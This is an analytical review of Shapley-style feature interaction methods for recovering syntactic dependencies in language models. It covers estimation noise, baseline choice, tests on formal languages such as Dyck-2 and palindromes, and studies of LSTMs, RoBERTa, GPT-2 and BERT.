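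Their comparison with sampling methods is hard to interpret. They report a root-mean-square error of up to 0.40 for the samplers with 10 inputs and a budget of 10,000 runs, although 10 inputs have only 1,024 coalitions to evaluate. In another test with 10 inputs, two samplers both had an error of 0.39. Identical errors with such a large budget suggest that the programs computed slightly different quantities, not that sampling failed.

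### What the sparse methods recover from language

Kang and colleagues use the example "Her acting never fails to impress." Methods that score single words assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX assigns it to the pair. Kang and colleagues also tested SPEX on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Human annotators had marked the sentences needed for each answer. SPEX's ten strongest interactions contained a larger proportion of marked sentences than those of two other indices at every number of runs tested.

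A third case was a trolley problem reworded so that the trolley is heading away from the five people. Kang and colleagues asked two models whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", and took this as a sign that the model had memorised the usual version. In Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, they found a strong interaction between the opening "A" and "trolley". This pair would count as a grammatical match because "A" depends on "trolley" in a parse, but two occurrences of "trolley" in different sentences have no dependency path between them.

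None of these tests used a parse, and a high R² doesn't imply agreement with one. If a model just added up the effects of its words, an additive explanation would have an R² of 1 and every pair would score zero. Scores could also rank every dependency link above all other word pairs and still predict outputs badly because their sizes were wrong. R² is useful for checking whether an estimate captures the value function, but it doesn't show whether that function follows grammar.

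### How noise weakens a match with grammar

Estimation error can hide structure that the model has when its scores are compared with a parse. Tests like Jumelet and Zuidema's measure the average relative rank of a word's grammatical partner among all its possible partners, on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance is near 0.5. Suppose the partner's true score is 1 higher than every other candidate's, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The partner's expected rank is then the probability that it scores higher than a given competitor, which is 1 without noise, 0.76 if σ is 1 and 0.64 if σ is 2. A rank of 0.64 could therefore come from a model that follows the parse perfectly or from one that follows it loosely.

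Correlations shrink in a similar way:

observed r = true r × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between pairs. If the real differences have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 3, the reliability is 0.25. Noise multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the reliability, here 0.5, so a true correlation of −0.30 with syntactic distance appears as −0.15. This formula is exact on average for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations.

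Singhvi and colleagues found rank correlations of −0.05 to −0.09 for GPT-2. If the scores had a reliability of 0.25, the true correlations would be −0.10 to −0.18. For a measured correlation of −0.09 to reflect a true one of −0.30, the reliability would have to be 0.09, meaning that 91% of the variation between scores was noise. Noise could therefore partly explain the weak correlations, but it would have to be severe to hide a strong relationship.

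### How error can create a pattern

The norm that Singhvi and colleagues use for interactions over the whole vocabulary has an additional problem. A signed score is as likely to be too high as too low, but noise in a vector makes it longer on average. If x is the true interaction vector and e is independent noise with mean zero, then

expected ‖x + e‖² = ‖x‖² + expected ‖e‖²

If two pairs have true norms of 0.10 and 0.30, and the noise has a typical norm of 0.30, their estimated norms will be around 0.32 and 0.42, so a threefold difference looks like a difference of about a third. A pair with no interaction would score 0.30. Using four times as many orderings would halve the noise and lower the two estimates to 0.18 and 0.34. The average score should therefore fall as the number of runs increases, and a claim that "all pairs interact" may only reflect a small sample.

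This can change the ranking if some pairs have more noise than others, which is likely. Suppose no words interact, and the noise has a norm of 0.2 for neighbouring words and 0.1 for words five positions apart. The estimated scores then fall with word distance, which can look like an effect of syntax. Comparing pairs at the same word distance, as Singhvi and colleagues do, would remove this pattern, but it would not remove noise that depends on the kind of word. For example, content words such as "film" might have more variable effects than function words such as "the".

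If every sentence gets the same number of runs, scores may be noisier in longer sentences, and the resulting fall in ranks makes it look as though the model loses track of grammar. If the scores are norms, the extra noise also raises them. Because long sentences contain more pairs at large syntactic distances, pooling all lengths could then produce a positive correlation between score and distance and hide a negative one.

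Sparse methods introduce a different kind of error because they discard small coefficients. "The" barely affects the sentiment of a review, so its link to a noun may be too weak to be kept. The link then ties at zero with unlinked pairs, and its rank is close to chance. A researcher might conclude that the model ignores articles, even though the estimator removed the evidence. The number of coefficients kept is a severe limit for long texts. A 200-word review with ten sentences has 190 dependency links, while SPEX kept an average of 114 coefficients for reviews of that length, including those for single words. A coefficient for a set of four words can contribute to the scores of six pairs, so more pairs than coefficients may receive a score, but weak links are still the most likely to be lost. Removing small coefficients can also help by reducing noise among unlinked pairs, which makes strong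 links easier to distinguish.

### Checks that a study should report

Repeating the estimation with a new random seed is the most informative check for the computation it requires. The correlation between two independent sets of scores estimates their reliability, which can go into the formula above. If two runs correlate at 0.25, an observed correlation of −0.15 with syntactic distance corresponds to about −0.30 after correction. Two runs also remove the noise term from the squared norm, because the dot product of two independent estimates of the same vector x has an expected value of ‖x‖². For sparse methods, a high correlation between runs is less reassuring, since both may discard the same weak links.

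A study should also plot its final statistic, such as the average rank of linked words, against the number of model runs, because the ranking can still be changing when the average error looks small. Separate curves for different sentence lengths and word distances would show whether some groups of word pairs need more runs to converge than others.

Comparing estimates with exact scores on short sentences can reveal errors that recur every time the estimator is run. Exact scores for a 12-token sentence take only 4,096 runs of the language model, so a researcher can check how much the estimator changes the comparison with the parse. Testing the estimator on longer sentences requires an artificial value function with known interactions, like those that Thies and colleagues built from randomly chosen Möbius coefficients. One version should contain only single-word effects of realistic size.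 If its estimated pair scores correlate with syntactic distance, the correlation comes from the estimator rather than from interactions in the language model.

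## Tests on formal languages whose rules are known

A formal language is a set of strings that follow explicit rules, so anyone who knows the rules knows which symbols depend on each other. Jumelet and Zuidema tested the pair scores on three such languages before turning to English.

For each language, they generated well-formed strings from a grammar, then corrupted them with as few changes as possible. They trained small neural networks to tell the two kinds apart, using 80% of the strings for training and 20% for testing. The networks had one layer and a hidden state of 20 numbers, and reached 100% accuracy on both sets. The published scores come from LSTMs, but Transformers gave similar results.

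Jumelet and Zuidema call a network with perfect accuracy on a formal language a grey box. Nobody has inspected its workings, but they argue that its accuracy shows what it relies on. If the network follows the grammar, a faithful interaction method should give high scores to the symbols that the grammar links.

### Average relative rank

The measure of success is the average relative rank (ARR). For each symbol, the researcher sorts its interactions with all the other symbols and finds the position of its grammatical partner:

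ARR = average over linked pairs of ( rank of the partner / highest possible rank )

The lowest interaction has rank 0. An ARR of 1 means that the partner always comes first, and random scores give about 0.5.

Take the string "([])", in which the outer brackets match each other and so do the inner ones. Suppose a method returns these invented scores:

| | ( | [ | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | – | 0.5 | 0.1 | **0.9** |
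| [ | 0.5 | – | **0.3** | 0.2 |
| ] | 0.1 | **0.3** | – | 0.1 |
| ) | **0.9** | 0.2 | 0.1 | – |

Each symbol has three possible partners, with ranks 0, 1 and 2. The correct partner comes first in three rows, giving a relative rank of 1 in each. In the row for "[", the partner's score of 0.3 comes second to 0.5, so the relative rank is 1/2. The ARR is (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.875. The inner pair has the same score in both of its rows, but that score ranks second in the row for "[" and first in the row for "]".

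The printed formula divides by N − 1 for a string of N symbols. But each symbol has only N − 1 partners, ranked from 0 to N − 2, so a perfect score of 1 is possible only if we divide by N − 2, as here, or also rank the symbol's interaction with itself. The difference is small in a string of 20 symbols.

### The identity rule

In the simplest language, the first two symbols are identical and the rest are random, as in "aabcb", so only the first two positions depend on each other. Strings have up to 20 symbols, drawn from a three-letter alphabet. Jumelet and Zuidema corrupted a string by changing one of its first two symbols, for example turning "aabcb" into "cabcb".

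| Baseline | Joint ablation | Archipelago | SII | STII | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Expected, well-formed strings | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected, corrupted strings | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Without a baseline, the plain Hessian reached 0.93, and multiplying it by the input lowered this to 0.66.

When zeros were used as replacements, no method found the link every time, even in a language with a single rule. SII and STII always found it when the replacement strings were sampled from either set. The other three methods each reached 1.00 with strings from one set but did much worse with strings from the other.

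Archipelago's results make sense given its attribution formula, which measures what a pair adds to the baseline string. Inserting "aa" at the start of a well-formed baseline leaves it well formed, so the output doesn't change, but inserting "aa" into a corrupted baseline repairs it and the output rises.

### Nested brackets

The second language, Dyck-2, consists of properly nested round and square brackets. Its grammar has four rules, each with probability 0.25:

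S → [S], S → (S), S → SS, S → nothing

"([])" and "()[]" are well formed, but "([)]" is not. The most recently opened bracket must be closed first, so a reader has to remember which brackets are still open. Jumelet and Zuidema used 15,000 strings of up to 20 symbols, with at most four levels of nesting. They corrupted a string by changing one bracket into any other.

| Baseline | Joint ablation | Archipelago | SII | STII | Integrated Hessians |
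|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.684 | 0.466 | 0.555 | 0.583 | 0.591 |
| Bracket swap | 1.000 | 0.528 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.837 |
| Expected, well-formed strings | 0.916 | 0.250 | 0.921 | 0.876 | 0.723 |
| Expected, corrupted strings | 0.884 | 0.554 | 0.895 | 0.820 | 0.665 |
| Interventional, symbol frequency | 0.822 | – | 0.876 | 0.881 | – |
| Interventional, frequency by position | 0.821 | – | 0.885 | 0.906 | – |
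| Interventional, joint | 0.938 | – | 0.923 | 0.952 | – |
| Observational | 0.956 | – | 0.989 | 0.991 | – |

The choice of baseline affected the scores far more than the choice between SII and STII. Changing the baseline from zeros to swapped brackets raised SII's score from near chance to perfect, while the two indices never differed by more than 0.075 under the same baseline. Avoiding a baseline didn't help, since the Hessian, which uses none, scored only 0.413, or 0.542 after multiplication by the input.

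A network that follows the grammar perfectly can therefore appear to have hardly learned it. SII with zeros alone would have suggested that the LSTM barely used matching brackets.

### Why swapping brackets works

The swap baseline replaces each round bracket with the square bracket that faces the same way, and vice versa. For "([])", suppose the network returns 1 for every well-formed string and 0 for every other string:

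- Swapping nothing leaves "([])", and the output is 1.
- Swapping only "(" gives "[[])", and the output is 0.
- Swapping "(" and its partner ")" gives "", and the output is 1.
- Swapping "(" and "[" gives "[(])", and the output is 0.

Swapping one bracket breaks its pair, and swapping its partner too repairs it. With all other brackets in place, the pair difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 for a matched pair and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for an unmatched one. Averaged over all contexts, SII and STII both give matched pairs 1.33 and unmatched pairs 0.33. In longer strings, a matched pair still scores at least twice as much as any unmatched pair under either index, so the ideal ARR is 1.

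The network never received a zero vector in place of a bracket during training, so its perfect accuracy doesn't determine how it responds to one. Integrated Hessians has a similar problem even with swapped brackets, because its path runs through points halfway between a round bracket and a square one.

Archipelago may fail for a different reason. Its detection step gives the matched pairs in "([])" a score of 4 under the swap baseline, but gives every unmatched pair a score of 1. If enough unmatched pairs count as interacting, the grouping step merges the whole string into one group, which no longer shows which brackets match.

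The swap baseline requires knowledge of the grammar, since the researcher must know that round and square brackets are interchangeable as long as both brackets in a pair change. Jumelet and Zuidema acknowledge that it is unclear how to apply this to natural language. One could replace "dog barks" with "dogs bark", where changing one word breaks the agreement and changing both restores it. But this would test only agreement, and other grammatical links would need their own replacements.

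The observational baseline doesn't need such a map, but its score of 0.989 for SII is hard to interpret. If all the replacements were well formed and fitted the remaining symbols exactly, a perfect classifier would return 1 for every coalition, and every pair would score 0. The high rank must therefore depend on corrupted or imperfectly fitting replacements, or on small differences in the network's confidence.

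### Palindromes

The third language, in the appendix, consists of strings whose second half mirrors the first in a different set of symbols, such as "abBA". Each symbol depends on its mirror image. The 5,000 strings were up to 18 symbols long, drawn from a set of ten symbols. The fixed mapping replaces symbols but keeps the mirror pattern, for example turning "abBA" into "cdDC".

| Baseline | Joint ablation | Archipelago | SII | STII | Integrated Hessians |
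|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.450 | 0.356 | 0.472 | 0.472 | 0.505 |
| Fixed mapping | 0.980 | 0.452 | 0.933 | 0.921 | 0.637 |
| Expected, well-formed strings | 1.000 | 0.439 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.693 |
| Expected, corrupted strings | 0.943 | 0.717 | 0.892 | 0.917 | 0.535 |
| Interventional, symbol frequency | 0.777 | – | 0.804 | 0.760 | – |
| Interventional, frequency by position | 0.836 | – | 0.817 | 0.792 | – |
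| Interventional, joint | 1.000 | – | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |
| Observational | 0.939 | – | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |

Zeros are again nearly useless as a baseline, and both versions of the Hessian score 0.523. The fixed mapping is no longer the best baseline for SII and STII, though it has the same structure as the bracket swap. Replacing one symbol breaks its pair and also replacing its mirror image repairs the pair, so a classifier that judged every damaged string correctly would again score 1. The score probably falls to 0.933 because of how the network responds to strings with several errors. It was trained and tested only on minimally corrupted strings, but most coalitions cause more damage.

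Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently fail to recover the correct interactions. Their conclusion is fair for brackets and palindromes, but each method recovered the identity rule perfectly with one of the baselines.

### The sign of joint ablation

Joint ablation's published ARR of 1.000 with swapped brackets doesn't follow from its printed formula. A matched pair should score v(all) − v(all without i and j) = 1 − 1 = 0, because swapping both brackets leaves the string well formed. An unmatched pair should score 1 − 0 = 1. ARR gives the highest score the highest rank, so matched pairs should come last and the ARR should be 0.

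This must be because joint ablation used a different formula or ranking from the printed one. Two obvious adjustments to the whole experiment would not explain it. If the experiment had measured the score for "corrupted", joint ablation would rank matched pairs first, but SII would rank them last, which contradicts its published ARR of 1.000. Taking absolute values would leave matched pairs at 0, still in last place.

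Either of two changes would produce the published result. Reversing the subtraction gives 0 for matched pairs and −1 for unmatched ones. Subtracting the joint score from the summed effects of the two single brackets gives the pair difference in the full context, with scores of 2 and 1 respectively.

The identity rule with corrupted replacements should distinguish the reversed formula from the pair difference. Replacing both of the first two symbols always makes the string ill-formed, while replacing only one leaves it well formed about a third of the time. An ideal classifier would therefore have an ARR of 0 under the reversed formula and 1 under the pair difference. The published value of 0.53 matches neither.

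Jumelet repeats the formula and the results unchanged in his thesis, so the published descriptions don't make clear which sign the ranking uses. Reversing the subtraction is the simpler change, but it would also alter what the English results mean, because a high score would then go to a pair of words whose joint removal does the least damage to the output, or even improves it.

### What perfect accuracy shows

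Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a perfect model must rely solely on the grammar, "without resorting to spurious heuristics". For the identity rule, accuracy does guarantee an interaction. With any fixed ending, the network scores strings that start with "aa" or "bb" above its threshold and strings that start with "ab" or "ba" below it. Hence

f(aa) + f(bb) − f(ab) − f(ba) > 0

An additive network would make this expression exactly 0, so no network can solve the task by adding up separate effects of the first two symbols. A network that solves it could compare the two symbols directly or memorise which of the nine possible pairs are allowed, and accuracy doesn't show which.

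The argument is weaker for brackets because the task has a shortcut. A well-formed string has as many "(" as ")" and as many "[" as "]". Changing one bracket into any other makes at least one of these pairs of counts unequal. For example, changing "[" to "(" in "([])" gives "((])", which has two "(" and only one ")". A network that counted the four kinds of bracket and ignored their order would therefore also reach 100% accuracy, although it would wrongly accept "([)]".

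The interaction scores provide evidence against this shortcut. For "([])" with the swap baseline, a pure counter gives "(" an SII score of 1 with its partner ")", 1 with "[", and 0 with "]". The partner only ties for first place, as it does for the other three brackets. If tied symbols share their ranks, the counter's ARR is 0.75. The published ARR of 1.000 therefore suggests that the LSTM does track nesting. Because this evidence comes from the ARR and not the accuracy, the test of the method partly depends on the method itself.

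Corrupting strings in more ways would help. For example, swapping two brackets turns "([])" into "([)]" without changing the count of any bracket, so a network also trained on such examples couldn't reach 100% accuracy by counting alone. Reporting accuracy on the strings that the coalitions produce would also be useful, since the interaction scores depend on the network's outputs for those strings.

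Even perfect accuracy on every possible string would not reveal a network's internal algorithm. One network might keep a stack of open brackets, while another might repeatedly delete adjacent matching pairs. If their outputs were identical, SII, STII and joint ablation would give identical scores under every baseline made of real symbols. These methods can recover the rules that a network's outputs follow, but they can't show how the network applies them. Jumelet and Zuidema make the related point that the architecture isn't very important because their procedure treats the network as a black box.

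### Networks built by hand

The alternative is a glass box, a network whose weights are set by hand to carry out a chosen algorithm. Jumelet and Zuidema cite Hao, who used such networks in 2020 to evaluate feature attribution methods on formal languages. They acknowledge that this gives stronger guarantees than training a network and inferring its rules from its accuracy.

A hand-built network has a known response to zeros as well as to symbols, so a researcher can tell whether a strange score comes from the formula or from the network's response to an unnatural input. It is also a better test for the Hessian, because two networks can agree on every string and still have different derivatives. But training may produce very different weights from those a person would choose, so success on a hand-built network doesn't guarantee success on a trained one.

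*XAI-Units* (2025) extends this approach to a software package that pairs datasets with models whose internal mechanisms are known. It covers feature interactions, effects that cancel out and outputs that change abruptly, and defines the desirable attribution scores for each case in advance. The benchmark evaluates feature attribution methods, so it doesn't directly show which pair score is best for finding syntax.

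### The Attribution Generalisation problem

Jumelet and Zuidema ask whether evidence of faithfulness from a small, controlled task carries over to a large language model, which they call the Attribution Generalisation problem. The zero baseline is the clearest example. It did badly on all three formal languages, but SII and STII matched dependency trees best with this baseline when tested on English with RoBERTa, a much larger model.

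Jumelet and Zuidema give two possible explanations. The formal languages may be poor predictors of which method works on English, or they may be good predictors and the language model may use dependency structure less than expected. In the second case, a method that matches the parse less well could be more faithful to the model. The English scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Jumelet and Zuidema think it is too early to conclude that small artificial tasks can't be predictive, and they suggest studying which properties make a task predictive.

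Some results hold in all three languages. SII and STII score at least 0.82 with every expected baseline, and neither ever scores perfectly with a baseline of zeros. The problem may therefore come less from changing languages than from moving to a network with a large vocabulary and extensive training on real text. A zero vector could be close to neutral among RoBERTa's embeddings but far from neutral among the four embeddings of a bracket network.

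In a later chapter of his thesis, Jumelet tried to narrow this gap with a much richer artificial language. He derived a grammar with about 2.5 million rules and a vocabulary of 54,497 tokens from 500,000 parsed sentences from books. He used it to generate 7.5 million sentences and trained small language models on them. Because the grammar assigns an exact probability to every token, he could calculate the best performance any model could achieve.

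He measured performance by perplexity, where a value of 100 means a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. The best possible value for predicting the next token was 183.1, and a small model with GPT-2's architecture reached 192.8. For masked tokens, the best possible value was 63.9 and the best model reached 71.1. These models come close to the true distribution but don't match it, so the argument from perfect accuracy no longer fully applies.

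The generated text is also less natural than English, with sentences such as "The human ceased me to be average." The GPT-2 architecture reached a perplexity of 115.0 when trained on the original book sentences, but its perplexity on generated text was higher. Jumelet takes this as a sign that the grammar lost some linguistic cues.

He didn't compute interaction scores for these models but calls doing so a natural next step. He also suggests varying the complexity of the grammar to see how faithfulness changes as models become less accurate. Since the grammar supplies the true probabilities, such a study could compare the model's scores with the interactions of an ideal predictor instead of with the tree. It could then avoid the assumption that linked words should interact most.

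Jumelet also writes that his choice of feature interactions for this purpose "may have been suboptimal". He began the study in 2021, when mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model through its internal components, was still new. He thinks mechanistic tools may have less severe faithfulness problems, though he sees value in the more abstract explanations that attribution methods provide.

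## Syntactic dependencies in English sentences

In English, unlike in a bracket language, a dependency tree is only a hypothesis about which words a model combines. Saphra and Lopez tested it on an LSTM in 2020. Their interdependence score relies on contextual decomposition instead of removing words:

interdependence(i, j) = ‖h(i, j) − h(i) − h(j)‖ / ‖h(i, j)‖

Here h(i) is the part of the hidden state that the decomposition assigns to word i alone, h(i, j) is the part it assigns to words i and j together, and the double bars denote the norm. The numerator resembles a pair difference in the empty context, but the score needs no baseline because the LSTM always reads the intact sentence.

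The decomposition introduces its own error. Its parts add up to the model's output with a relative error below 0.00001, but the method may still divide that output incorrectly. Saphra and Lopez, whose score depends on this division, point out that changing the other words of a sentence can alter the part that supposedly comes from the chosen words alone.

### Interdependence in an LSTM

The LSTM had one layer with a hidden state of 400 numbers. Saphra and Lopez trained it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and computed the scores on the English Web Treebank, a corpus with gold-standard dependency trees. Parser errors therefore affect the results less than in the later studies, which used spaCy.

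An LSTM retains less information about a word as it processes later ones, so Saphra and Lopez used the hidden state at the later of the two words. Even then, the hidden state retains less about a word eight positions back than about an adjacent one. Distant pairs might therefore score low regardless of grammar, and average interdependence did fall as the distance between the words increased.

To separate syntactic distance from linear distance, they compared only word pairs that were equally far apart in the sentence. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", for example, "asked" and "student" are two positions apart and share a dependency link. "The" and "trick" are also two positions apart, but they are four links apart. If the LSTM composes meaning along dependency links, "asked" and "student" should have the higher interaction score.

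They also separated closed-class words, such as determiners and prepositions, from open-class words, such as nouns and adjectives. A determiner is almost always followed by a noun within a few words, while an adjective can appear in many constructions. Without this control, differences in predictability could look like syntactic differences.

Average interdependence broadly fell as syntactic distance grew, for both word classes and at each distance in the sentence. The trend was clearer for words further apart in the sentence. Saphra and Lopez suspect that neighbouring words also affect each other for non-syntactic reasons, such as priming. They reported the results as plots of averages, each over at least 100 pairs, without a correlation coefficient, so the strength of the effect is less clear than its direction.

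Saphra and Lopez had run the same experiment for their April 2020 version with logits instead of hidden states, and found the same trend. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on where in the network they measured it, though the logits are computed directly from the hidden state.

Their experiments with artificial data show that high interdependence can also come from memorisation. They generated a million random symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000 and inserted 1,000 instances of a rule modelled on "either … or", in which an opening symbol is followed by a span of any other symbols and then a closing symbol. In one training set, each span also occurred 1,000 times outside the rule, so the LSTM could learn it as a familiar phrase. In the other, the spans occurred only inside the rule.

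The LSTM trained on familiar spans learned the link between the opening and closing symbols sooner, but it failed to predict the closing symbol after a new span. Interdependence between the opening symbol and the span was much higher in this model and rose throughout training. Saphra and Lopez conclude that LSTMs build long-distance relations out of short phrases they already know. The result also means that a high score doesn't require a rule linking the two parts. Frequent English phrases could score high for the same reason, and sorting words into two broad classes only partly controls for this.

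### RoBERTa and acceptability judgements

In 2023, Jumelet and Zuidema moved from an LSTM to RoBERTa-base, a masked language model from 2019. They used a version fine-tuned on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. The unacceptable ones contain an error of syntax, meaning or word form. The model's predictions had a Matthews correlation of 69.70 with the correct labels, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

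The 14-token limit and the exclusion of sentences with split words left about 60% of the validation sentences. Jumelet and Zuidema computed SII and STII exactly, so sampling error can't explain any difference between the two fixed baselines, zeros and padding. They then measured the average relative rank (ARR) of each word's parent in the spaCy tree, leaving out the root of each sentence, which has no parent.

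| Baseline | SII | STII | Joint ablation | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.746 | 0.741 | 0.702 | 0.577 |
| Padding token | 0.668 | 0.708 | 0.757 | 0.516 |
| Interventional, word frequency | 0.714 | 0.704 | 0.518 | – |
| Interventional, joint | 0.696 | 0.658 | 0.491 | – |

All the SII and STII scores are well above the chance level of about 0.5. With an ARR of 0.746, the parent would rank third on average among the nine possible partners in a ten-word sentence. The interaction scores are therefore associated with the parse, but they are far from recovering the tree.

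The best method depends on the baseline. With zeros, SII comes first, STII second and joint ablation third. With padding tokens, the order is reversed, and joint ablation gets the highest score in the table. Replacing the missing words with random ones lowers joint ablation to chance, while SII and STII remain at 0.658 or above. A researcher who tried only padding would therefore have recommended joint ablation, which does worst under every other baseline except zeros, where only Integrated Hessians scores lower.

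Joint ablation may fail with random words because it uses only one altered sentence per pair, and replacing any two words of a short sentence with random ones usually makes it unacceptable. SII and STII use thousands of coalitions and could detect differences that a single replacement misses.

SII and STII vary less across baselines here than they did on the bracket language. SII's lowest and highest scores differ by 0.078, compared with 0.445 for brackets. The two indices also score close to each other, differing by at most 0.040 under the same baseline. Jumelet and Zuidema give no margins of error, so SII's 0.005 lead over STII with the zero baseline is weak evidence of a real difference.

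### Why zeros do well

The zero baseline gave SII and STII their best scores on English, although it did poorly on brackets. Jumelet and Zuidema infer that a zero vector is more neutral among RoBERTa's embeddings.

This inference assumes what the experiment is supposed to test, because a higher ARR is evidence of a better baseline only if RoBERTa combines words along dependency links. If it instead combines neighbouring words, for example, the baseline with the highest ARR could be the one that distorts the model most. For brackets, the grammar provided an independent reason to expect a high rank. CoLA provides a weaker reason, since a model can detect many errors without working out the full tree.

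A test of whether zeros are neutral shouldn't involve the parse. One could replace a few unimportant words with zeros and measure how the model's answers change. Hase and colleagues ran similar experiments on film reviews and found that zeros reduced BERT's accuracy more than mask tokens did. They used a different model and task, but their result gives some reason to doubt that zeros are neutral for models of this kind.

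### What joint ablation may be measuring

Joint ablation's score of 0.757 is the best in the table, but it needn't reflect interactions. Jumelet and Zuidema illustrate a good match with "I mixed the sugar into the butter", for which joint ablation with padding has an ARR of 0.93. In a standard parse, "I", "sugar" and "into" all depend on "mixed". If "mixed" has the largest effect by itself, it ranks first as a partner for every other word.

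This gives three of the six links a perfect relative rank of 1. For the other three, the parent is among five remaining candidates, and if these are ordered randomly, the parent's expected relative rank is 0.4. The ARR is then (3 × 1 + 3 × 0.4) / 6 = 0.70, even if no words interact. This calculation assumes that the ranking follows the printed formula for joint ablation, but the bracket results cast doubt on that assumption. With the opposite sign, "mixed" would come last for every word, and the high score would need a different explanation.

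SII and STII subtract the effects of single words, but they could still be biased towards a word that interacts with all the others, as the main verb might.

### Sentence length and the model's verdict

Jumelet and Zuidema found that the ARR falls as sentences get longer. For joint ablation with padding, the rank correlation between ARR and sentence length was −0.38. They don't find this surprising, since a word in a longer sentence has more words to interact with, so its strongest interaction is less likely to be with its parent.

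That explains why the parent comes first less often, but not why its relative rank falls. A random ranking puts the parent first a quarter of the time in a five-word sentence and one time in 13 in a 14-word sentence, but the parent's expected relative rank is about 0.5 in both. The correlation of −0.38 must therefore come from some real difference between short and long sentences. One possible cause is that parents tend to be further away in long sentences. Another is that removing two words out of 14 usually does less damage than removing two out of five, which would leave smaller differences between pairs. Estimation noise cannot be the cause, because joint ablation with a fixed baseline involves no sampling.

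The published averages come from sentences short enough for exact computation. If the trend continues beyond 14 words, the match would be weaker in ordinary written English, where sentences are often longer.

Jumelet and Zuidema also tested whether the extracted structure matches the parse better for sentences that RoBERTa rates as acceptable, as it might if the model uses dependency structure to judge them. The rank correlation was 0.14 (p = 0.036). They call this relatively weak and conclude that the extracted structure only partly drives the model's understanding of a sentence.

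If the test was two-sided, these values imply a sample of roughly 220 sentences and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.27, so the true correlation could be close to zero or twice the reported figure. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because it concerns whether the model accepts a sentence, not whether its answer is correct. A model that used syntax perfectly would reject ungrammatical sentences, for which a parser's tree is least reliable. A rejected sentence also has a low score that can't fall much when words are removed, so its interaction scores may be less informative.

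Comparing the ARR for correct and incorrect verdicts among sentences of the same length would be more informative. An even better test would use errors that can be detected only from the dependency structure, such as a verb that agrees with the wrong noun.

### Position in GPT-2 and BERT

The RoBERTa scores came from a model fine-tuned to judge grammar. Singhvi and colleagues instead studied word prediction on WikiText-2 in GPT-2, an autoregressive model from 2019, and BERT-base-uncased, a masked model from 2018. They used STII and took a norm to summarise each pair's effect on the probabilities of all tokens.

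*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* first examines the effect of position, using two distances. The pair distance is how many positions apart the two interacting tokens are. The prediction distance is how many positions apart the predicted token and the nearer of the two are. When GPT-2 predicts the next word after "The dogs near the gate", "dogs" and "gate" have a pair distance of 3. Their prediction distance is 1 because "gate" comes directly before the predicted word.

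In both models, the average interaction fell steadily as either distance grew. The plotted averages are roughly 0.5 to 0.6 for GPT-2 and 0.2 to 0.3 for BERT. Singhvi and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that the models treat distant context more like an unordered bag of words, whose effects simply add up.

The difference in score level between GPT-2 and BERT is harder to interpret. The preprint suggests that masked models behave more linearly, but the two models also differ in training data, tokenizer and prediction confidence. BERT uses the words on both sides of the gap and can often predict the missing word more confidently, which lowers its scores because they are divided by the output's norm.

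Because position has a clear effect, any test of syntax has to control for it. Singhvi and colleagues sorted the token pairs into cells, each with one pair distance and one prediction distance. Within each cell, they calculated the Spearman correlation between interaction and syntactic distance. This rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that pairs closer together in the tree tend to interact more strongly. They included a syntactic distance only if it had at least 50 data points, and showed a correlation only if its p-value was below 0.05.

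### A reversed conclusion

The project has reported opposite results on whether masked or autoregressive models follow syntax more. The 2023 abstract *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution* reported a stronger syntactic effect in masked models and said that autoregressive models favour recent words. Singhvi and colleagues kept this conclusion in their March 2024 preprint, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*. The version published in July 2025, *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, found a consistent syntactic effect in the autoregressive model but not in the masked one.

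| | Preprint, March 2024 | Published paper, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 and BERT | GPT-2 and BERT |
| Text | WikiText-2 | WikiText-2 |
| Maximum input | 50 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Replacement for removed tokens | Padding token | Not stated |
| Estimator | An approximation based on STII, no sampling method named | Permutation sampling |
| Printed weight of a coalition S | \|S\|! (n − \|S\| − 1)! / n! | Number of coalitions of the same size |
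| Significant correlations | All negative, stronger in BERT | All negative in GPT-2, mixed in BERT |
| Model said to show a strong correlation | BERT | GPT-2 |

The reversal is less complete than the headline claims suggest. Although the preprint's introduction states that masked models "but not" autoregressive ones show a strong correlation, its results section reports that all significant correlations are negative and that they are stronger in the masked model, especially for tokens far apart. GPT-2 therefore shows an effect in the expected direction in both versions. The main change is in BERT, whose correlations went from consistently negative to mixed.

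The published paper doesn't mention the earlier result or explain the change. It suggests that BERT's correlations are mixed because masked models may handle position in less intuitive ways. But this explanation would apply equally to the preprint, where BERT gave the clearer result.

The paper also cites the LSTM study by Saphra and Lopez as evidence that autoregressive models handle syntax more consistently than masked models. That study included no masked model, so it can't support the comparison. The preprint had cited it more fairly, as a reason to expect negative correlations in general. The published paper's other evidence is a 2024 study by Ahuja and colleagues, which found in a different setting that autoregressive models are more inclined to generalise along syntactic lines.

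### Could the shorter inputs explain it?

The change from 50 to 20 tokens affects the two models differently. GPT-2 predicts each token only from those to its left, so cutting the text after 20 tokens removes the later predictions but doesn't change those within the first 20. Exact STII scores for the remaining predictions would also stay the same, because a token with no effect on the output doesn't alter the scores of other pairs.

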